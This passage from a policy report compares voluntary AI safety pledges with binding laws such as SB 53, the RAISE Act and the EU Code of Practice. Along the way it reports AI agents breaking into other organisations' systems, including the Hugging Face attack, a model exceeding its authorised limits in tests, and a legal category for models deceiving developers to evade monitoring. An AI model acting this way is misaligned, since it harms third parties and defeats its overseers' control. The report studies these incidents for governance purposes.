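One motive is reputation. If the public can't tell careful firms from careless ones, an accident at one company hurts the reputation of all of them. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found that they emerged only in industries that citizens and officials thought lacked self-control, could not be trusted or were inherently unsafe. AI companies have similar worries. When six of them signed an agreement at the White House in September 2026, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed the need to build public confidence in the technology, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

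Companies may also want shared standards. Suppose thorough testing delays a new model by a month. If only one developer tests, it loses customers to its rivals, but if all developers test, none of them loses much. Voluntary commitments can also be more flexible than laws. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that voluntary measures let companies try different methods and follow one approach in countries with different laws.

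Some people who run AI companies are also afraid of what the technology could do. They could test their models without promising anything, but a public promise makes it harder for investors or a later chief executive to cut the testing, and it gives employees something to hold the company to.

### Promising in order to avoid a law

A company may also make a promise because it fears something worse. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, modelled a polluter that can reach an agreement with a regulator or take its chances with the legislature. In its simplest form, the firm volunteers if

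V ≤ p × L

where V is the cost of the promise, p is the probability of a law without the promise, and L is what that law would cost the firm. A 30 per cent chance of a $100 million law therefore supports a promise costing up to $30 million. If the chance of a law falls to 5 per cent, the firm will promise no more than $5 million of effort, even if its product is just as dangerous as before.

The government must also prefer the agreement. Suppose the $100 million law would be worth $200 million to the public, a net gain of $100 million. With a 30 per cent chance of passing, it has an expected net value of $30 million. A promise that costs the firm $10 million and is worth $45 million to the public has a net value of $35 million, so a government that counts everyone's gains and losses should accept it. But the firm would have spent up to $30 million, and a tougher negotiator might have won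 much more protection. In Segerson and Miceli's model, the protection an agreement provides depends on each side's bargaining power as well as on the strength of the threat of legislation.

Agreements can also be cheaper than laws because firms choose their own methods, as Segerson and Miceli point out in an earlier working paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997). If the firm could do everything the law requires for $28 million, a 30 per cent chance of the law passing would be enough to make it promise full protection. If flexibility only cut the cost to $80 million, the firm would offer less than the law requires unless the law was at least 80 per cent likely to pass.

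The simple model takes the probability of a law as given, but *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant 2003) lets the parties influence it. If $5 million of lobbying would reduce the chance of the $100 million law from 30 to 20 per cent, the firm's expected loss without an agreement falls from $30 million to $25 million, including the cost of lobbying. The firm will then promise at most $25 million of effort. Lobbying can therefore weaken voluntary commitments as well as laws.

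Firms may also free-ride, since a law usually threatens a whole industry. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, found that some firms still have reason to volunteer. For example, five firms might each have to pay $20 million under a law that is certain to pass unless the industry does $50 million of safety work. Three firms could split the work for about $17 million each. If one dropped out, the other two would face $25 million each and would prefer the law, so all three have reason to stay. The other two firms avoid the law and pay nothing.

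These calculations also assume that a promise ends the threat of a law. If the promise only cut the chance of a law from 30 to 20 per cent, it would be worth $10 million to the firm instead of $30 million. The calculations also assume that the firm keeps its word, but it can save money by doing less once legislators have dropped the bill. Legislators would then have to notice and start again. *Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) uses a more elaborate model and finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delay. With AI, the delay could matter more than the savings, because the systems are improving quickly.

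### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

The chemical industry provides some of the best evidence on whether firms keep such promises. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and people who lived far from a plant did not distinguish between companies. In October 1989 the Chemical Manufacturers Association responded with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

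The codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on pollution. King and Lenox (2000) point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a firm could meet the duty to reduce waste by using less paper in its offices. Companies set their own targets and assessed their own progress, without any required outside check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had never expelled a member for falling short.

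King and Lenox compared members with other chemical companies using the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database of emissions that factories must report. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and branch of the industry, so that a large plant wouldn't look badly run just because it produced more.

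Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than similar companies that did not, and King and Lenox found no evidence that membership made them improve faster. In some of their models, members improved more slowly. The gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between firms, but that method relies on the few firms that joined or left during the period. The results therefore give little reason to think the programme reduced its members' emissions, but they don't show that it made members worse.

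The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the same period. A member could therefore truthfully advertise a large improvement that had nothing to do with Responsible Care. Non-members began improving faster after 1990, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have directed public attention to the companies outside it. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, and the study did not measure other aims of the codes, such as preparing for accidents.

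Nuclear power had a more successful programme. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, inspects American nuclear plants. It twice gave its findings to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which ordered a shutdown in one case. King and Lenox think this threat of a penalty helped, but they note that the nuclear industry had fewer companies and that regulation limited competition among them. Frontier AI also has few companies, but they compete intensely.

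A defender of the chemical association's programme, quoted in the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), said that it had since replaced the old codes and introduced a mandatory security programme with third-party verification. King and Lenox had recommended this kind of outside scrutiny, though security is only one part of what the codes covered.

### The White House commitments of 2023

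In July 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight commitments from seven AI companies. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous capabilities, share information about risks, report on their models' limits, and protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. They said they intended to follow the commitments until regulation on the same issues took effect.

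Wang and colleagues turned the text into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had outsiders test its models. They looked for answers in what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, and Apple lowest, with 13 per cent. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17 per cent and 11 of them, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero.

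These scores suggest that outsiders could confirm about half of what the companies had promised, not that the companies broke the rest. Wang and colleagues counted only what companies disclosed, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company with excellent security has good reason not to describe it in detail. Some of the companies barely developed models of their own, so protecting weights mattered less to them. Apple had been a signatory for only about five months.

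A high score also doesn't prove that the commitments changed anything. OpenAI might have tested its models and published the results anyway. The six highest scorers all belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for large developers, and might have scored well just because they had more staff to write reports. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report after six months on what they have done to meet each commitment, partly to show whether they would have done the same without it.

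The July commitments had a loophole. They applied only to models more powerful than any already released, so a company slightly behind its competitors could launch its best model yet without being bound by them. The September version instead covered any model more powerful than the company's own previous best.

### The Seoul commitments

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies made a more specific promise. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, explaining which risks it considered intolerable and how it would keep its models below that level of risk. If a company could not keep a model below that level, it would not develop or release it.

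Four more companies signed later. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found in the December 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that twelve companies had published frameworks. By that count, at least eight of the twenty signatories, including Mistral, had still not published one ten months after the deadline. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to have such a plan, so anything they have published since then is weaker evidence of whether they keep voluntary promises.

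Companies also disagreed with outsiders about what they had promised. Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short document on its safety about three weeks later. In August, Time magazine reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which also cover openness about testing. Google said it was keeping them. The commitments set no exact deadline for such documents and appointed nobody to settle disputes.

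Publishing a framework is easier than following it. The promise not to develop a dangerous model requires no sacrifice from a company until it has such a model, and by then it may have spent billions of dollars and have competitors close behind.

### Why a promise to pause is fragile

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the best-known promise to pause. From 2023, it committed the company to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a new version. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published plans for improving safety and regular reports on risk. In it, Anthropic argues that the world could become less safe if careful developers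 stop while careless ones continue.

Even a company that cares a great deal about the danger has some reason not to pause alone. Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the risk of a disaster, and each would pay $1 billion to remove one point. A developer that pauses alone removes one point, worth $1 billion to it, but loses $4 billion, mostly because customers leave. It ends up $3 billion worse off. If all five pause, none loses customers to the others, so the cost falls to $2 billion each. Together they remove five points, worth $5 billion to each, so each ends up $3 billion better off.

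The joint pause is also unstable, because a developer that resumed work while the others waited would save at least $2 billion and add only one point of risk. The companies would need a way to check that everyone had stopped and a penalty for anyone who had not. They may not be able to arrange the penalty themselves, because antitrust rules, as King and Lenox note, often limit how far companies can punish one another for breaking a collective agreement.

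Anthropic already had competitors when it wrote its first policy, which allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency caused by a reckless rival. The 2026 revision made competition an ordinary reason not to pause, rather than an emergency exception. If, as the R Street Institute says, the lead in AI keeps passing among five or six companies, few will ever have a lead large enough for a promise like Anthropic's to apply. Advocates who had cited the original promise as proof that a developer could bind itself lost their best example.

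### The pauses of 2026

Six months later, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work, although no law required it. Their agents had broken into other organisations' systems, and the companies wanted time to improve their controls. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describe the August pauses. The Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026) and Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) cover the September pauses.

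| Company | What it stopped | How long |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Some training that prepared its latest models for release | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk training exercises | Several weeks |
| OpenAI | Other training of its most capable models, and their use with tools | From late September, until it was confident in further safeguards |
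| OpenAI | October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No new date reported |

OpenAI held back while its competitors kept going. Two days after the news about GPT-6.1 Astra, Google announced a new flagship model, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). In the five-developer example, no company would hold back alone. But disaster in that example is a risk that everyone shares, and OpenAI had more immediate reasons to stop. Another intrusion by its agents could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and a stricter law. Under the threat model, the summer's intrusions should have made companies willing to do more.

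Most of the pauses are therefore stronger evidence that a company will stop after its own systems have visibly caused trouble than that it would stop because of a test result. The best evidence for the latter is OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. But that decision also roughly matched OpenAI's commercial interests, because few businesses want an agent that exceeds its instructions. A model that obeyed its users perfectly but could help one of them build a biological weapon would be a harder test of a company's commitment to safety.

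Anthropic paused after it had weakened its promise, so a company can evidently pause without having promised to. But a company that pauses voluntarily also decides when to resume. OpenAI, for example, judged for itself when its safeguards were good enough to restart the August run.

Pledges to let in outside evaluators could make that judgement less private. On 12 September, Dario Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) embedding independent evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the industry's pace and seeking cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, but the other two need competitors or governments to agree. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed the essay, but ANI's report of the exchange does not mention him making the same pledge. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta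 Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg suggested an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation may need "informed outsiders" who can see what a company does and penalize it. Embedded evaluators would be well informed, but whether they are outsiders depends on who pays them and who can dismiss them. They could penalize a company only if they were free to tell the public or a regulator what they found.

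### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page that sets out four layers of oversight:

- controls that monitor models during training and use, for dangers such as hacking and help with biological or chemical weapons
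- an internal team to check that the controls work and fix any faults
- an independent external auditor
- a review by a committee of the company's board.

The accord is voluntary, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), and no court can enforce it. Trump called it "morally binding" but also described the approach as self-policing. Open Magazine reported that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force, which would count as a threat in Segerson and Miceli's sense. Companies had reason to doubt that threat, since Trump vowed the same day never to "stifle" AI. Segerson and Miceli's model predicts undemanding promises like this one when a law seems unlikely.

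Officials met the signatories again on 3 December. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company agreed to set up its internal team and hire an external auditor by the end of the year, and promised minimum standards for its controls by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim to" have an independent committee of the board review compliance by that date. They agreed to these dates a month after the Democrats won Congress, which made a binding law more likely. The timing fits the threat model, but the administration would probably have needed to set some dates whoever had won.

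Unlike the 2023 commitments, the accord provides for outside auditors, and it now has deadlines that journalists can check. But the December milestones concern hiring, internal standards and meetings. None commits a company to publish its auditor's findings, and the minimum standards are internal, much like the targets chemical companies set for themselves.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the accord's audits and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assessments and would benefit if companies had to use accredited auditors, but her question is still a good one. Bullock had similar doubts about the Illinois law, under which developers pay their auditors.

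### Whether promises weaken support for laws

Even a promise that companies keep could hurt the coalition if it persuades people that they no longer need a law. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) tested this with environmental rules, in experiments on voters, activists reached through the conservation group Audubon, and government officials. Fairly modest voluntary programmes by companies made all three groups less inclined to seek much stricter regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

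Malhotra argues in a Stanford GSB (2019) article that companies may act voluntarily to signal that they are solving the problem and that strict rules are unnecessary. The experiments don't measure how often companies have this motive, but they suggest that the strategy can work on activists and officials, who know more about regulation than most voters. The result also resembles that of the carbon-tax experiments, where a minor green policy reduced support for the tax.

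A loss of support for a law isn't always bad for the public. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) notes that self-regulation can be cheaper to run, but any benefit depends on companies making a genuine effort. Responsible Care didn't guarantee that effort, because a member could adopt every code and pollute as much as before.

There are reasons to expect a similar effect with AI. Frontier developers are few, so getting nearly all of them to sign a commitment is relatively easy. A photograph of six chief executives with the president comes close to the condition in which Malhotra and colleagues found the largest effect, even though Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers did not sign. People also find it harder to judge whether an AI company has kept a promise than whether a shop has stopped giving out plastic bags.

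But the public was already wary of AI companies in 2026, and a promise may reassure people less if they distrust the firm making it. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which people chose between policies whose features varied at random. On average, people preferred government authority over AI to private authority, and safety to innovation. Brazilians, however, leaned slightly towards self-regulation by technology companies, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference.

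Survey evidence on trust is mixed. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) suggests that people who trust AI highly may be less supportive of government intervention, so a promise that raised this trust could reduce support for a law. In the seven-country study, however, trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support for regulation. Neither study tested whether people still wanted a law after hearing about a company's safety promise, which is what Malhotra and colleagues tested for the environment.

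Legislators have kept trying to regulate AI after companies made promises. California's legislature passed SB 1047 a year after the 2023 commitments, and the European Union adopted its AI Act. Seven weeks after the accord of September 2026, Trahan proposed a stronger version of her bill, and polls showed that voters wanted a crackdown. Promises therefore do not always stop legislation, but we cannot tell from these cases how much stronger the demand for laws would have been without them. The accord may have had more effect on Republicans who were looking for a reason not to vote for Trahan's bill.

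A survey could test this fairly cheaply. Researchers would describe the White House accord to a random half of the participants, then ask everyone whether the government should require independent audits. They could tell some participants that all the leading companies had signed and others that only half had. Another group could read about the accord and learn that no court can enforce it. If reading about the accord lowered support for audits except in this last group, advocates could counter the effect by explaining what the accord leaves out.

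Advocates can also ask each signatory whether it would support a law requiring what it has promised. A refusal would give legislators some idea of how firmly the company intends to keep its word.

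## What binding rules add and what they cost

Legislators based the first binding rules for frontier developers largely on the developers' own promises. This made the rules easier to accept but let companies decide much of what the law requires of them.

### From safety plan to legal duty

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote similar plans within eight months. At Seoul, governments got other companies to promise the same. California made such plans a legal requirement in 2025 with SB 53. In the law's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), the legislature noted that the major developers had already made such plans an "industry best practice", but that some developers disclosed too little to protect the public.

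A large frontier developer must now write a plan, publish it and follow it. The plan must cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a model is dangerous, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its models internally. The law targets catastrophic risks, meaning foreseeable risks that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. If a company breaks its own plan, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million. A misleading public statement about whether the company follows its plan is also a violation, unless the company made it in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

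Unlike a pledge, the law covers companies that never promised anything. It also requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. This could matter because the intrusions of 2026 involved systems that OpenAI and Anthropic were still testing.

But SB 53 still lets a company weaken its plan if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause from its voluntary policy in February 2026, and a developer could make the same kind of change to its legal plan. The penalty also gives companies a reason to be vague, because a promise to test models "as appropriate" is harder to check, and harder to break, than a promise to test every model for four weeks. Wang and colleagues had recommended that voluntary commitments name a specific goal and the evidence that would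 show a company had met it, but SB 53 requires neither for model testing.

Employees may be the best source of evidence that a company has broken its plan. SB 53 bars developers from punishing safety staff who report a violation or a serious danger, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous way to report internally. If an employee shows that a report contributed to her dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. These protections cover only people whose job involves assessing or managing safety incidents. An engineer on another team who notices the same problem has to rely on California's older whistleblower law.

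### Six arrangements compared

New York and Illinois copied most of SB 53, often word for word. New York's terms in the table come from the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act. The terms of SB 315 come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. "Operations" means the number of calculations used to train a model.

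| | Who is covered | Who sets the content | Who checks | Sanction | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 White House pledges | The 16 companies that signed | The White House and the companies | Nobody | None | Each company, for itself |
| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter | Signatories with models that pose systemic risk | Independent experts, though each company writes its own framework | The EU's AI Office | None of its own, but the AI Act's fines apply to the underlying duties | The AI Office, with companies and experts |
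| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers that offer models in the EU, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | EU legislators, in general terms | The AI Office | Up to 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | EU legislators, though the Commission can adjust the computing threshold |
| SB 53 (California) | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Each company, on ten topics | The Office of Emergency Services and the attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation | The legislature, with yearly advice on definitions |
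| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | Each company, on ten topics | A new office in the financial regulator, and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The legislature, though the office can add reporting duties |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | Each company, on ten topics | A yearly outside auditor, the emergency agency and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | The legislature, with yearly advice from the agency |

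New York's legislators required slightly more than California's. A New York plan must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each topic, while plans in California and Illinois must describe how it "approaches" them. New York also charges large developers the cost of running its new office, so the office depends less on the state budget. The largest difference is the office's power to make rules, because the office can use it to demand more information without waiting for the legislature.

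Illinois adds rules to keep the yearly auditor independent. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must get access to unredacted documents, but the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid note-taking. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the law and followed its plan, and assesses its internal controls in detail. An auditor could still truthfully report that a company had followed a very weak plan.

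The state penalties are small for companies of this size. Suppose a developer with $20 billion in revenue can earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model a month early, in breach of its plan, and regulators have a one-in-five chance of catching it. Under the EU's maximum fine of $600 million, the expected penalty would be $120 million, more than enough to deter the company. California's expected penalty for a single violation would be $200,000. SB 53 does not specify how to count violations, so a court might find more than one, but it would need to find 250 for the expected penalty to match the gain. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes New York's original penalties, which were ten times higher than California's and still would not have deterred this company.

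A state law can still influence a company through publicity, or by producing documents that help other people sue. A company may also obey a law simply because it is the law. These effects are hard to measure, and they may well matter more than the fine.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The Code of Practice lies between a pledge and a law. Under the EU AI Act, every developer of general-purpose models must document its models, give information to companies that build on them, have a copyright policy and summarise its training data, though open-source developers are exempt from some of these duties. A developer whose model poses systemic risk must also test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

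These duties are binding but broad. The Code, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. Its safety chapter requires a company to write a safety framework, submit a report on each covered model before release, and bring in outside evaluators in many cases. Deadlines for reporting an incident range from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for some injuries.

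Companies must comply with the Act whether or not they sign the Code. Those that refuse to sign have to show by other means that they comply, and the Commission has warned that they may receive more requests for information. The Commission can also take a company's commitments under the Code into account when setting a fine.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in the summer of 2025, although Mistral had lobbied for an exemption from the Act two years earlier. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to meet the transparency and copyright duties in its own way. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. No major Chinese developer was among the first signatories.

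In Segerson and Miceli's model, a firm volunteers because a law might pass. Here the law has already passed, so a firm compares the Code with other ways of complying. If following the Code costs $12 million and proving compliance another way costs $15 million, the firm should sign. If the Code adds $5 million of work that the Act does not require, signing costs $17 million and the firm should refuse. The drafters could therefore ask for somewhat more than the legal minimum, as long as signing still cost less than the alternative. Meta's refusal suggests that they came close to that limit, at least for a company that releases open models.

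### What enforcement shows so far

As of December 2026, regulators have had little time to enforce any of these laws. SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the Illinois duties to publish a plan and hire an auditor begin in 2028. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

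The Commission does not appear to have fined a developer under these provisions, but that is weak evidence that developers comply. Investigations take time. France imposed the first large fine under the EU's data protection law eight months after the law took effect, and Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion after five years. Regulators also miss violations. If five out of ten developers break a law, and a regulator has a one-in-ten chance of catching each violator in the first year, there is a 59 per cent chance that it will catch none of them that year.

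The Commission usually starts with a request for information. It has to explain the purpose of the request and set a deadline, and it can fine a company for a false, incomplete or misleading answer. If the answer is insufficient, the Commission can examine the company's model, and it can eventually order the company to restrict or withdraw the model. The Commission doesn't have to publish its requests, so it may have made some that aren't public.

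The first prominent allegation under California's SB 53 came in February 2026, weeks after the law took effect, when a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as a high cybersecurity risk. The group said that OpenAI's own plan therefore required safeguards against the model acting on its own, and that the company had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that its plan required those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods, and that it was confident it had complied. No court has ruled. The dispute shows that a plan is hard to enforce when the company that wrote it can also claim to know what it meant.

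A stronger challenge followed the attack on Hugging Face. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation and subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of September. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* notes that a subpoena is not a finding of guilt. Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), his office called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. OpenAI said the suit seemed to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified.

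CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* names public nuisance and the state's Unfair Competition Law as the legal grounds for the suit. Both are much older than SB 53 and offer stronger remedies. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), while the penalty section of SB 53 provides only for fines.

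It is also unclear whether SB 53 required OpenAI to report the attack. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident, three of which require actual harm: tampering with or theft of model weights that injures or kills somebody, loss of control that does the same, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which would require dozens of casualties or $1 billion of damage. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, and nobody has reported damage on that scale. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. OpenAI's agents were in a cybersecurity test when they broke out, so lawyers could argue either way.

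Legislators could fix this by requiring companies to report serious near misses, such as any unauthorised intrusion by a model into another organisation's systems. SB 53's duties do at least add to those under other laws, so a company cannot defend itself against a nuisance claim by showing that it followed its plan.

Enforcement has also brought new officials into the coalition. A bipartisan group of attorneys general, including Bonta, asked Congress in September to regulate large AI developers, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Tom's Hardware reports that Florida's Republican attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a court to stop OpenAI's work on frontier models unless the company accepted third-party oversight and other conditions. Attorneys general have their own staff and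 can act without a new law, but their priorities differ and a court case can take years.

### How a weak rule can lower safety

A binding rule may even make a product less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that develop an AI product. A general-purpose developer first chooses how much to invest in the model's safety and in its performance. A specialist then adapts the model for a field such as medicine, and can add to both. Customers pay more for a safer and better-performing product, and the companies split the revenue. A regulator can set a minimum level of safety for the developer, the specialist or both.

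A simplified version with only the safety investments gives the main result. Suppose each point of safety brings in $1 million, which the two companies share equally. Adding x points costs a company x²/100, in millions of dollars, so each extra point costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds points until the next one would cost more than the half-million dollars it gets back. Each stops at 25 points, so the finished product has 50. Each company then receives $25 million, pays $6.25 million for safety, and makes $18.75 million.

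Now suppose a regulator requires the specialist's finished product to have at least 40 points. The developer can then add nothing and leave the specialist to add all 40, at a cost of $16 million. The specialist makes only $4 million, while the developer makes $20 million, more than before. The rule has lowered the product's safety from 50 points to 40.

| Minimum for developer's model | Minimum for finished product | Final safety | Developer's profit | Specialist's profit |
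| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 50 | $18.75 million | $18.75 million |
| None | 40 | 40 | $20 million | $4 million |
| 30 | None | 55 | $18.5 million | $21.25 million |
| 30 | 60 | 60 | $21 million | $21 million |

In the last row, both companies earn more than they did without regulation. They could have agreed to add 30 points each, but either would have gained by breaking the agreement and adding less. The rule makes the agreement credible. Laufer and colleagues found that such gains exist in a wide range of cases, which gives companies another reason they might support regulation.

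They proved that at least one weak rule on the specialist backfires whenever costs have this quadratic form, both companies would have invested in safety and performance without a rule, and investing in either safety or performance does not make the other too expensive. Weak rules on both companies can also backfire, but in their model a rule on the general-purpose developer alone never does.

The results depend on strong assumptions. Laufer and colleagues treat safety as a single number that the regulator can measure perfectly. They assume that the specialist can add safety but never remove it, although they acknowledge that adapting an AI model can weaken its safeguards. Their proofs involve one developer and one specialist, so the specialist cannot switch to a competitor that sells a safer AI model. They also assume that customers pay for safety, which is doubtful when the people at risk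 are strangers.

SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 apply to frontier developers, not to the businesses that adapt their models, and they don't set a minimum level of safety, so this kind of backfiring is a poor argument against them. The model gives more reason to worry about proposals to regulate only how people use AI. A federal law that stopped states from regulating AI development but let them regulate its use would create similar incentives, unless the law also put real duties on developers.

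### Whether rules go out of date

Critics often object that AI changes faster than legislators can amend a law. Dean Ball, one such critic, points out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) that a threshold based on computing power covers more models as computing gets cheaper, and eventually reaches small companies that may be unable to comply. Some early thresholds also missed reasoning models, which gain much of their ability from additional training after the main run. Companies now update their models almost weekly, which makes it hard to say what counts as a new model.

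The opposite error, failing to cover a dangerous model, may be more dangerous. Ball estimated that algorithms were becoming about 400 per cent more efficient each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to produce today would take only a fifth as many next year. A company could then build a model as capable as today's most dangerous ones without coming under the law.

Ball would regulate companies instead of models, and the state laws already do so in part. They count computing used for later training, and they reserve most duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But a start-up could raise $2 billion from investors, train a model above the computing threshold and still not have to write a safety plan, because it had no revenue. California's legislators knowingly accepted this risk. They wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies' models might become dangerous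 and that another law might then be necessary.

Legislators can also let officials update a law's details. California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The European Commission can change its computing threshold without a new law. Such powers help a law keep up with the technology, but they also give companies officials to lobby after the public has stopped paying attention.

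A decision not to adopt rules can also become outdated. Two years after Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which included a shutdown requirement, he signed an executive order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue AI agents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

### Expertise and the cost to small firms

Governments also struggle to hire people who understand frontier models, because AI companies pay far more. California sends incident reports to its Office of Emergency Services, which has more experience responding to disasters such as wildfires than assessing AI models. Letting developers write their own plans reduces the problem, since officials don't have to design the tests, but someone still has to recognise a bad plan. New York's and Illinois's charges on developers could help pay for specialists, and safety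 institutes could advise the states, so the shortage is a better reason to fund regulators properly than to have no rules.

Rules with high fixed costs burden small firms more than large ones. If a safety plan and an audit cost $5 million a year, they take 1 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million, but only 0.025 per cent at one that earns $20 billion. The state laws exempt most small firms from these costs. A developer above the computing threshold but below the revenue threshold mainly has to report incidents and publish a short description of each model, including details such as its release date, languages and intended uses.

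Different state laws can multiply the cost for everyone. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call the result an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the same three laws as a common regulatory model. The second description is more accurate for frontier safety, because the laws define catastrophic risk almost identically and a company could probably use one plan in all three states. It would still have to meet the strictest incident-reporting deadline, 72 hours in New York and Illinois, and pay for the Illinois audit.

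### Private oversight bodies

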